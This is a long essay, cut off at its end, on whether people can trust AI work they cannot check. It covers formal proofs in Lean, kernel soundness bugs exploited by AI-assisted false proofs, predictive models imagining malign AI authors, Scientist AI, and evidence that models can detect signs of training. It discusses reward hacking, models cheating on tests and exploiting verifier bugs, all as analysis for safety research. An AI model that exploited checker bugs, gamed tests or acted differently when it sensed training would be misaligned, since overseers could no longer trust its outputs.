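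Shlegeris agreed about GPT-3 but not about later systems. He thought a model that had learned to answer questions well, by the standards of human raters, would have to be thinking about deception to be dangerous. Another commenter asked why developers could train a model to design a working generator if they couldn't train it to say whether people will be happy. Ramana Kumar, also a commenter, replied that developers can measure whether a machine works and train the model on the result, but have no such measure of whether people will be happy with what follows. If that is right, models' ability to build things may improve faster than their ability to warn about them, without anyone intending it.

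Even a truthful warning is useful only if someone believes it. If the AI replies that the design is safe and gives its reasons, a user who can't evaluate them gains little from the answer. Wentworth added that trial and error works only if people can recover from their errors, and acting on malicious advice even once might make recovery impossible.

A third reply treats this as a problem with inventors in general, since a human engineer could have designed the same generator and made the same mistake. The solution might be to train inventors to look for misuse, for example through structured interviews and teams whose job is to find harmful applications. The person who suggested this thought it would help but not solve the problem completely, and added that no AI could solve it completely either, since none will know everything. Wentworth accepted that GPT-N was not essential to the story,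 but argued that a system's ability to detect subtle problems has to grow along with its ability to build things. If an AI can design machines that people cannot reason about, better training won't change that, so the AI has to do the reasoning too.

### Handing over the research itself

One reader of the fusion story suggested keeping such a model secret and having its designers ask it how to make AI safe. Wentworth expected the same problem, because even well-meaning designers would not know what to ask about the answer. He expanded on this in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want.

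The post opens with a comic sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client takes the answer as a yes in principle. Wentworth considers even this scenario too optimistic, because the client has hired a real expert. People who don't know a field can't reliably tell its experts from confident fools. He argues that they also can't reliably prompt a model to write as an expert, or reward it for expert work, because they can't tell which of its texts an expert would have written. They also won't notice when they have failed.

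Better interfaces would help a little. Wentworth repeats a story about an aircraft whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side, so pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels. A small rubber wheel on one lever solved the problem. But whoever designs the interface has to know which mistakes to prevent. Wentworth's main advice is that people who hope to hand this research to an AI should first learn as much of the subject as they can. They don't need to master it, since even a modest improvement in their understanding will help them catch somewhat more of the errors.

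A later reviewer of the post accepted that an AI expert might be deceptive and that ignorant users would miss some failures, but found the post unfair to the people it criticised, who rely on the principle that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer argued that if this principle were mostly false, someone who had solved the whole problem would be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong solution, which doesn't seem to be the case. The reviewer thought that a cautious developer might benefit somewhat from outsourcing by going one step at a time and thinking hard about each proposal, with strong safeguards against deception that nobody yet knew how to build. A reckless developer would probably end up like the client in the sketch.

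Good ideas may be unusually slow to win agreement in alignment research. A reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* pointed out that people debating alignment, the closest thing to AIs debating it, struggle to agree. Yudkowsky and Christiano have argued for years without settling how hard the problem is. But neither claims to have a finished solution, so their disagreement is poor evidence about whether researchers would recognise one.

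## The view that the model should supply a machine-checkable proof

Wentworth's examples depend on what a person can judge. Some researchers want to replace this judgement with a proof, supplied by the model, that each design or program meets its specification. The proof would be detailed enough for a small program to check every step. Users would reject anything whose proof fails, however good it looks. If the proof passes, they wouldn't need to understand the design or program, or know whether its author was skilled or honest.

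Leonardo de Moura (2026) makes this argument for mathematics and software in *Lean*, the slides of a talk about the proof assistant he created. He told the audience that nobody has to trust anything but a small program called the kernel, not even him or his automation. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied the idea to dangerous AI in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that checking a proof takes very little intelligence, even if finding it takes superhuman intelligence, and that even a superintelligence cannot prove something false. They concluded that people should run powerful AI only with proof that it meets their safety requirements.

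*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes what a machine-checkable proof would require for a system that acts on the physical world. The system's developers would need a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. A proof about a bridge would therefore be about equations for steel and wind, and only measurements can show whether those equations fit the real bridge. Proofs about numbers and programs mostly avoid this difficulty, and the best evidence so far comes from them.

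### How a proof assistant works

One of de Moura's examples is the statement that 3 is odd. The user first defines "*n* is odd" to mean that there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k* + 1, then writes the claim about 3 in Lean's language, which gives the formal statement. To prove it, the user supplies a value of *k*. If *k* is 1, Lean calculates 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 and accepts the proof. If *k* is 2, Lean gets 5 and reports an error.

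A single number is enough here because the claim is only that some *k* exists. To prove that the square of every odd number is odd, the user supplies a function instead. It takes any *n*, along with a *k* showing that *n* is odd, and returns a number showing that *n*² is odd. Since

(2*k* + 1)² = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1,

the function can return 2*k*² + 2*k*. Lean checks that this would be the right sort of evidence for any input, much as some programming languages check in advance that a function will always return a number and never a word. It doesn't have to try any particular *n*, so a finite check covers infinitely many cases. An engineer could deal with all 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs to a 64-bit adder in a similar way, by proving that if the circuit gets the last *i* bits of the sum right, it also gets the next one right.

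People rarely write proofs in this much detail. They give Lean commands such as "simplify" or "use induction", and other parts of Lean, or an AI, fill in the steps. None of this software has to be reliable, because it passes the finished proof to the kernel, which checks each step against the rules of the logic. A faulty command or a dishonest model may produce a bad proof, but the kernel should reject it.

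Users also need to check what the proof assumes. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so someone could cheat by adding the desired theorem as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom that a proof relies on. Ordinary mathematics needs three: two statements are equal if each implies the other, a member can be chosen from any non-empty collection, and objects that some relation groups together can count as one. The list also shows if an author has left a gap in the proof.

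The theorem shown on the screen may not be the one that the kernel checked, because a Lean file can change how Lean reads the text that follows. Users can guard against this by writing the statement in their own file that imports only Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A program called Comparator then tests whether the submitted theorem matches that statement. Users can also export the proof as a data file, which cannot run code, and check it with kernels written by other people in other programming languages. Neither check establishes whether the statement expresses what the users meant.

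Mathematicians went through all these steps in November 2026 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The hypothesis is that every point where the zeta function equals zero, other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, is a complex number whose real part is 1/2. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof in 17 million lines of Lean.

Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the checks as they finished that day. Lean compiled all 175,187 files without errors, and the proof relied only on the three standard axioms. The exported proof took up 62 gigabytes. An independent kernel called nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepted it in just over three minutes. Older versions of two checkers didn't support one construction in the proof, and they failed safely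 by giving no verdict.

The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled it, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as already defined in Mathlib, a definition experts had vetted. The communities accepted the proof without waiting for work explaining its new ideas, though they said they looked forward to such work.

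### Evidence from mathematics

The Riemann proof is strong evidence that people can sometimes rely on an output they could not have made. Mathematicians had failed to find a proof since 1859, but took only about a day to establish that this one was correct. The check would have been just as good if the author had been trying to fool them, provided the kernels work.

Until recently, a machine-checkable proof took too much work for all but a few people. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, gives the example of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than a grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, and after several years the referees would say only that they were 99% certain of it. Hales and others then wrote a formal proof of about 500,000 lines,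 which took about 20 work-years.

In August 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and produced 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. It averaged over a million lines a day, compared with 25,000 per work-year for the Kepler proof. Line counts overstate the AI's advantage, though. According to Anthropic's technical account, about 2.5 million of the lines were generated boilerplate. Hales describes another project, on packing balls in 24 dimensions, in which pruning cut an AI's 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

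Long proofs also take more computing to check. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to examine the Fermat proof. He ran it in a sandbox, since unfamiliar code might delete his files, and his computer soon ran out of memory. He would make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026, on the blog Xena). Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. That is a lot of computing for one mathematician, but reading 13 million lines would have taken far longer, and a reader would have missed things.

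Claude was translating a theorem that people had already proved in the 1990s, so few doubted the result. It is harder to tell how many errors formal proofs prevent in new work. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Xena reports that three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error, and that none of the three came with Lean code. But even if Lean code made no difference, there would be about a one in six chance that three retracted papers all lacked it, and these three share the same error.

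Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, objected to treating OpenAI's results as settled on the day they came out. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he writes that he believes claims Lean has verified, but that doing so is "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

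Friedman's reason is that doubt helps mathematicians understand a claim as well as catch errors. He takes an example from the writer David Bessis, the claim that a straight line crosses a circle at most twice. Someone who tries and fails to picture a third crossing will see why the claim is true. In Friedman's view, Lean mechanises the doubting half of this process, and someone who receives only the certificate gets none of the understanding.

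He is right about understanding, but "authority" is a poor description of the check. Sutherland published the Riemann files with instructions, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the test without trusting Sutherland or Alpöge, though they do have to trust the software, which very few people have read. How much the lack of understanding matters depends on what the proof is for. A mathematician who wants to use the ideas elsewhere still has most of the work to do, but an engineer who needs an adder to add correctly may be satisfied to know that the proof passed the check.

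### Evidence from software

In early 2026, an AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, in Lean. The new version passed the library's tests. The AI then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes), at any compression level, returns exactly the original. No test suite could establish this, because the number of possible inputs has about 2.6 billion digits. De Moura said that nobody had expected this to be possible yet.

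The theorem covers only data that the library itself has compressed. It doesn't cover what happens when the library opens a damaged or malicious file from someone else, how much memory the library uses, or whether it makes files smaller. It also applies to the Lean version, not to the C original that people use. That spring, a programmer who attacked the new library found two bugs. One was in a part that nobody had written a specification for, and it let a specially made file crash the program. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. Neither bug contradicted the theorem, but a user who took "proved correct" to mean "safe to run on any file" would have been wrong.

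A single success also doesn't show how often a model can supply a proof on request. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues measured this in *VeriContest* (May 2026) on 1,006 problems from programming competitions. The models wrote programs in Rust, and a tool called Verus checked the proofs. A typical problem has 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof. Many of the proof lines state loop invariants, facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. In a search through a sorted list, for instance, one invariant is that every item before the current search range is smaller than the target.

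The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote code that passed all the tests for 97.5% of the problems. But when Xie and colleagues gave it correct code and a correct specification and asked only for the proof, Verus accepted its first attempt for 13.8%. On a subset of 200 problems, they then let it revise its proofs using the error messages. After ten rounds it had an accepted proof for 48.5% of them, compared with 20.5% after ten fresh attempts without error messages. When the model had to write the specification, code and proof itself, it succeeded on 6.8% of all the problems.

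Someone who refused every program without a proof would therefore have gone without a program for about half of these problems, although the model could write working code for nearly all of them. These false rejections deprive the user of useful programs but don't make the accepted ones any less reliable. Real software could be even harder to verify, since the benchmark leaves out floating-point arithmetic, complex data structures, and any problem that an AI agent and a human expert could not verify in about 40 minutes.

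In other ways, the scores understate what models could do. Xie and colleagues built most of the benchmark with a coding agent that ran on an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The agent had templates and a collection of useful lemmas, could run Verus repeatedly, and got help from human experts when it was stuck. With that support, it helped produce accepted proofs for hundreds of the problems that GPT-5.5 mostly failed on the first try. Verus also relies on Z3, a large automatic solver, to decide whether each step follows, so it isn't the small trusted program that de Moura has in mind.

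By November, newer agents were doing this kind of work on a much larger scale. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the functions of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, in Lean. The agents tested each Lean version against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs and then proved theorems about it. A function counted as finished only after a second agent had reviewed the work. The agents had finished 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas.

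The 16% measures progress, not a success rate, so it can't be compared with the VeriContest scores. The theorems are about the Lean copies, and the evidence that a copy behaves like the original C code is still testing and an AI's review. But the work produced 418 bug reports about Python, and about 55 of the bugs can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Writing a proof forces the author to say what a function does in every odd case, and Andrews and Zhang think those cases are where the bugs are.

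### Bugs in the kernel

If the kernel has a bug, it may accept a proof of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so one such bug, called a soundness bug, can make every theorem provable. For years people found few soundness bugs, but in 2026 AI models became good at finding them.

In March, people working with Claude found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant. On July 22, Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) explains that the bug could not lead anyone to accept a false proof if they checked untrusted proofs in the recommended way, by exporting them and using Comparator.

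The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar, a co-author of a rival proof checker, published a "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

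The disproof was false and depended on a missing check in Lean's kernel. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the corrected release the same day. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week earlier, and the false proof relied on both bugs. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

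Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several other programming mistakes. The release of August 10 fixed five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists two of them as affecting people who used Comparator without an independent kernel. Selsam reported three more, this time using OpenAI's internal models, and these were fixed on September 14. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that all three needed a deliberately constructed input, so an author honestly trying to prove something would be very unlikely to run into them. For a while, the kernel was therefore a weak defence against a capable attacker, though it remained a good one against mistakes.

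### Whether more kernels help

De Moura took the Collatz episode as support for independent kernels, since it required different bugs in two programs, one of which was out of date. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew the opposite lesson. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published on July 30, Paulson (2026) compared exporting proofs for a second check to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start either. He wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel.

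Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every mistake Selsam had found in Lean's kernel so far. These are examples of what Paulson had asked for, although they came from a deliberate search for bugs and not from a theorem that anyone had believed. In September, nanoda caught the false proofs that used one of the three bugs but accepted a false proof that used another. The third bug affected only kernels built on Lean's runtime, and nanoda isn't one of them.

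If two kernels each wrongly accept one bad proof in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in 100 million. This estimate is reasonable for honest mistakes, but not when someone studies both kernels and designs a proof to get past them, because the errors are then no longer independent. A second kernel still makes the attacker's job harder, since they need to find a bug in each.

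Paulson's main complaint was that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and similar systems start from a few basic rules, and their developers derive more complicated features from those rules outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot create a contradiction. He calls this "honest toil" and admits it is like breaking rocks. Lean builds some of these features into the kernel, and the Collatz bug was in one of them. Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels, so they seem to accept part of this criticism.

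Joachim Breitner, of the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, supervised Claude as it wrote a kernel called con-leche and proved that the kernel accepts no proof of a contradiction. De Moura (2026) announced the result in October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The proof assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent. It needs some such assumption because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

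Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so con-leche could be unsound if that proof depends on a remaining bug in the kernel. This is unlikely unless someone arranged it. De Moura was more concerned about the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. A false proof would now have to get past both versions, which run on different software.

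De Moura warned in the same post that external kernels could not yet handle the largest projects, such as the Fermat proof or proposed libraries of more than a billion lines. Five weeks later, con-leche checked the 17-million-line Riemann proof in about three minutes on 64 processor threads, but libraries of a billion lines are still too large for external kernels to check.

### A bet on the next false proof

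After the Collatz episode, two specialists bet $256 on whether something worse would happen within a year. One had worked on formal verification and computer security for about eight years, and the other writes and reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative. The first wins if someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator but is wrong because it exploits a bug or its statement is subtly incorrect. At least two experienced Lean programmers must also examine and discuss the proof and take at least 48 hours to find the flaw.

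Both bettors expect more bugs, and expect some AI to exploit one. The first thinks reinforcement learning will be the reason, because companies are likely to reward models for proofs that Lean accepts, and models trained this way often learn to cheat. The second is betting that experts will notice quickly. An exploit has to survive in the exported file, where it can't run code to hide itself, and programmers can examine that file in many ways. When they wrote out the faulty part of the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reported an error before the kernel checked it. Reviewers of that proof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat. The second bettor worries most about volume, since a small exploit would be much harder to find in 100 million lines.

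The year is not yet up. If the first bettor wins, people will again need some reason to trust the model's honesty as well as the kernel, at least for proofs too long to read. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. That is mildly reassuring, though he could only count the attempts that people had noticed.

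## The view that trust must come from how the text was predicted

Machine-checkable proofs don't help with a new drug or a research plan, because nobody knows how to write the formal statement to be proved. Hubinger and colleagues considered such proofs in 2023 and set them aside because people could formally verify almost none of the outputs they would want from a powerful AI. The work on CPython suggests that they were too pessimistic about software, but their objection still holds for most other outputs.

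They proposed basing trust on the author instead. A patient who can't judge a treatment may still have good reason to trust the doctor. Similarly, people might rely on an artefact they can't check if they could be sure the model was predicting the work of someone competent and honest.

### How a prompt selects an author

Some process collects a model's text from the internet, and Hubinger and colleagues compare that process to a camera pointed at the world. In effect, the model estimates what state of the world would have put the prompt in front of the camera, then predicts what else the camera would show.

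They tried two prompts on GPT-3.5. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution, as most articles with that title would. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, a reference to Christiano's research centre, it wrote the introduction to a report claiming to present a full solution. The second prompt produced a more serious attempt, but the text doesn't show whether it was the best the model could do.

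The quality a user asks for is also evidence about the author. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly had two human players, but by 2022 at least one was almost certainly a computer. Likewise, a request for a better design than people usually produce makes an AI author more likely. A model that accounts for this will write what it predicts an AI would write.

Bayes' theorem shows how quickly the odds can change. All the numbers in this example are invented. Before considering quality, the model gives a 1% chance that an AI wrote a document like the one in the prompt. A fraction *h* of human designs and a fraction *a* of AI designs reach the requested quality. Then

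chance that the author is an AI = 0.01*a* / (0.01*a* + 0.99*h*).

| Requested quality | *h* | *a* | Chance of an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 1% |
| Best human design in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | 17% |
| Best human design in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 91% |
| Best human design in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 99.99% |

AI designers also fail more often as the request gets harder, but human designers' success rate falls much faster, and only the ratio matters.

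An AI author is dangerous only if it is malign. If one in ten of these AIs is malign, and they are as good at design as the others, the chance of a malign AI author rises from 0.1% in the first row to 10% in the last. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such an AI might publish work meant to manipulate anyone who later asks a predictor for it. The risk exists even if no such AI does, as long as the model gives some probability to one, and even if the model itself isn't superintelligent. They argue that nobody should trust a person trying their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and that the same goes for a model.

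They found a hint of the first step, in which the model predicts that the author is an AI. GPT-3.5 ended an article about the future of AI with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." But its developers had already trained it to follow instructions, which may have taught it to describe itself as an AI. When the line about the author came at the start of the article, the model filled in the name Sophia.

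By late 2026, exceptional work in mathematics was becoming a sign of an AI author, as it already was in chess. Reports of the Riemann proof in a model's training data would be good evidence that an AI wrote the next proof of a famous conjecture. They would be weaker evidence that the AI was malign, since the Riemann proof was correct. The danger depends on what share of such AIs are malign, which nobody knows how to measure. Hubinger and colleagues also noted that predicting future AIs' work is fairly safe if those AIs will probably be benign, but that people then have less need of the help. The method fails if the AIs will probably be malign, which is when people need it most.

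### Steering the model towards a human author

One remedy is to describe a world in which advanced AI is unlikely. The prompt could include news reports of a disaster that destroyed the world's chip factories, or even of a nuclear war after which some surviving safety researchers kept working. If this cut the initial chance of an AI author from 1% to 0.01%, the figure in the third row of the table would fall from 91% to 9%.

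This remedy is limited because a prompt supplies only observations, which a powerful AI could have faked. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a malign superintelligence already exists in secret and would fake whatever the prompt describes. If the events in the prompt had a 1 in 100 chance of happening without such an AI, the chance that it faked them is about 9%. If they had a 1 in 100,000 chance, it is about 99%. Each detail a user adds to rule out AIs also makes the whole story less likely, and past some point adding details does more harm than good.

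Developers could lower that 1 in 1,000 by training the model only on older text, from a time when a secret superintelligence was less plausible, but they would lose recent data and science. They can't easily avoid this loss by training on everything and then prompting the model with an imaginary past. Text about 2022 shows that there was no nuclear war in 2020, so a model trained on it may continue such a prompt as if it were fiction.

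They could also remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping that the model learns never to predict an AI author. Any AI-written text left in the data would make this less likely to work. A malign AI could also persuade people to write what it wanted, and that text would have a human author.

Another idea is to let the predicted author be an AI, but describe a world in which developers built their AIs by a safe method. The user would need to know which methods are safe, and anyone who knew that could build such an AI directly. Hubinger and colleagues thought this idea was more useful as a backup, in case the attempt to exclude AIs had failed.

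Users can also split a large project into short pieces, each of which a person could plausibly have finished. They can't feed one result into the next prompt, because a year of research that appears overnight looks even more like an AI's work. More runs also mean more chances of failure, and if each has an independent 1% chance of predicting a malign AI, about one in 100 will. The risk grows less with each added run if the runs depend on the same underlying fact, such as whether AIs of that period are generally deceptive, because then nearly all the runs are bad or nearly none are.

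The remaining option is to ask for less ambitious work. A user could write increasingly ambitious prompts and stop when the results no longer improve, since going further would only add risk. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that careful prompts could safely get work as good as any conceivable group of people could produce. They thought that asking for anything better practically guarantees that the model will predict text written by an AI.

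They raise a separate problem with forecasts. If a model predicts that a share price will fall, people may sell because of the prediction and make the price fall. A model that accounted for this influence might select self-fulfilling predictions, which could make the world more predictable without making it better. This matters much less for circuits and proofs than for plans and forecasts.

### Whether a predictor can go beyond its authors

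Ulisse Mini, who writes about AI safety, drew a less alarming conclusion from the same picture of prediction. In Mini's view, a text predictor might understand more physics than any human, but it would never output that knowledge, because no human author in its training data would have written it. If asked for the solution to an unsolved problem, it would just produce what people write under such headings, as GPT-3.5 did with the first prompt. The model would avoid the malign-author problem but be useless for the tasks most people want help with.

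In *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (2021), Leo Gao had accepted a similar limit on models that imitate people, but wasn't very worried about it. Gao imagined a model that imitates Einstein but has humanity's combined knowledge and runs 1,000 times as fast, and thought a model like this would probably be enough to help make stronger AI safe.

Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. A person making up a list of random words can choose anything, while the model has to work out what that person will choose. This shows that a predictor may need to be cleverer than the people whose text it predicts, which Mini had already granted. The question is whether the extra ability would ever show in the output.

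Predicting a document accurately can require a model to work out more than the author did, because authors often write down things they did not work out. A paper on a new alloy might describe how the alloy was made and then report the load at which it broke. The researchers read the load off a machine, but the model has to predict it from the description. A sufficiently accurate model could therefore predict how an untested alloy would behave, even if no human could have calculated the answer. It would still not produce ideas that no human author would have had.

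It also matters whether the model predicts documents from the future or only unusual ones from the present. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether extracts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often answered yes for an article with an earlier date but no for the same article dated after 2022. But the pattern was erratic, and an article could get a no with the date 2050 and a yes with 2100.

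The strongest AI systems of 2026 have clearly passed the limit, since no person had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mini had expected that reinforcement learning might bring out information that a predictor has encoded but doesn't output. The limit therefore still applies to pure predictors, but someone who uses more training to get past it can no longer assume that the model only predicts what an author would write.

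### Judging the process instead of the output

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith generalized the idea of trusting an author in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. He wrote that people can evaluate an output or the process that produced it. For example, a reader who can't follow the equations in a string theory textbook can still ask which professors wrote it and how.

Most real evaluation combines checking the work itself with judging how it was produced. Carlsmith points out that researchers often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good work and isn't just trying to please them. They have less such evidence about an AI, so they may need to check the same paper more strictly if an AI wrote it.

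Carlsmith suggests judging an AI's process by studying how its behaviour carries over from work that people can check to work that they can't, and by examining its internal workings. One possibility, close to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, is to train a model on so much of one excellent researcher's work that it reliably does what that researcher would do, even on problems where nobody can judge the result. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether this would work, but thinks experiments could help answer it.

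Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, proposed a training method for such problems in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). People would grade how an agent investigates a question, for example whether it identifies what remains uncertain and changes its conclusions when it finds new evidence. They would choose questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, so that they don't reward agents for agreeing with them. Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions and have them research and debate the questions whose answers people can't grade.

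Clymer suggests that developers hold back everything from after 2020 and see whether the agents make the discoveries that people went on to make. Success would be strong evidence of ability but weaker evidence of honesty, because people already know the answers and can catch a false one.

Critics in the comments focused on that weakness. One wrote that any agent trained to look trustworthy will look trustworthy. Good average results also mean little if an agent can recognise original research that nobody can grade, since it could do badly on that work alone. Clymer agrees that the method fails if the agents are already deceptive, and that developers need other ways to rule this out. The proposal is reasonable for agents that are roughly as honest as human researchers, and they don't need to be perfect to reach better conclusions than people would.

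### A predictor of facts instead of authors

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero to build a predictor that people could ask about facts directly. He calls it Scientist AI. He proposes changing both the training data and the way the predictor is trained.

A program would first sort the data into facts and claims. Only measurements, the results of running code, and proven mathematics would count as facts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The program would record this as a claim, along with who made it and in what context. The model would then learn to explain why people made each claim, and one possible explanation is that the claim is true.

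A user could then ask for the probability that a bridge design will carry its load, instead of asking what an engineer would write about it in a report. If a malign AI had written in favour of the design, the model would treat this only as evidence that somebody had made the claim. The user would not need to choose an author, provided the model learns to separate truth from what people say. Another program could propose the designs, and the predictor would judge them.

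The second change is to the training, which must never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, proved a bound on the chance that such training produces a dangerous predictor. They group possible predictors by how far their answers are from the ones the training aims at. Then, at every stage of training,

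chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*,

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply the share within a group. With invented values of one in a billion for *R* and 1,000 for *C*, the chance is at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because they consider harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training favours harmful results. The theorem doesn't establish either value for a real system. It also doesn't cover harm from accidental mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which an engineer would worry about as much as sabotage. For a chip with a backdoor, one wrong answer might be enough to cause harm, so predictors that would approve the chip could be much less rare.

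Their paper sets out requirements for sorting facts from claims, but no finished method. It also does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it has computed. The predictor would list the intermediate statements behind an answer and give a probability for each, so that people could inspect them. But some of what the model computes may not correspond to any statement in words. Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden goal would still have to produce a consistent pattern of wrong answers to be dangerous, and that such patterns are rare. This argument again depends on *R* and *C*.

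### Evidence about what the model is doing

All these proposals need evidence that the model is doing the intended kind of prediction. Its answers alone aren't enough, since a deceptive agent could behave well whenever anyone is checking. An experiment at LawZero suggests that this concern is realistic. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters at one sentence of a text, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy.

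With some examples in the prompt, the models could also learn to distinguish dropout, which developers have used in training, from a kind of random noise that people sometimes add when running a finished model. The researchers discuss the possibility that a model could use such signs to recognise that it is in training. The experiment weakens the assumption that a model can't tell when it is in training, though it doesn't show that any model behaves differently because of these signs.

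Developers know some facts about the process without looking inside the model, such as when they collected the training text, what they filtered out, and whether they used reinforcement learning. These facts can't prove that a model is honest, but they can make some kinds of dishonesty less likely. For example, a model that was never rewarded for persuading anyone has had less opportunity to learn how to do it.

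Reinforcement learning makes the author described in a prompt a less reliable guide to what the model will write. Carlsmith notes that models already cheat on coding tasks, for example by getting around the tests meant to check the code. A prompt that describes an honest engineer may not undo what a model has learned from being rewarded thousands of times for such cheating.

Training for a score need not destroy the predictive picture completely, though. Developers can penalise a model for moving away from its original predictions, and Hubinger and colleagues treat such training as another form of conditioning. If *p*(*x*) is the original probability of a text *x*, *r*(*x*) its score, and *β* the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between score and penalty gives each text a new probability proportional to

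*p*(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*).

In the ideal case, if the score is 1 when a checker accepts the text and 0 when it doesn't, training raises the probability of every accepted text by the same factor. It doesn't favour a deceptive design over a sound one that also passes. But suppose that in a million attempts the original model writes, on average, one sound design and 100 flawed ones that all pass the checker. About 99% of the accepted designs will be flawed, and after training the model will write accepted designs much more often. Real training may also end up far from the ideal, and the model may learn new ways to get past the checker.

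Scientist AI would avoid this by forbidding rewards for the effects of the model's answers, and a pure predictor would avoid it by having no reinforcement learning. For now, anyone who insists on either approach cannot use the strongest models.

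## Whether an honest error can be told from sabotage

The strongest models of 2026 have learned partly from text that people wrote and partly from rewards for work that passed a check. A flaw in such a model's work may come from either kind of training or from an aim to cause harm, and an engineer often can't tell which from the flaw itself.

### One flaw, three possible sources

Suppose a model writes a function that checks digital signatures, which prove that a message comes from its supposed sender. If anything unexpected happens during the check, the function accepts the message when it should reject it. Anyone who can trigger such an event can forge messages.

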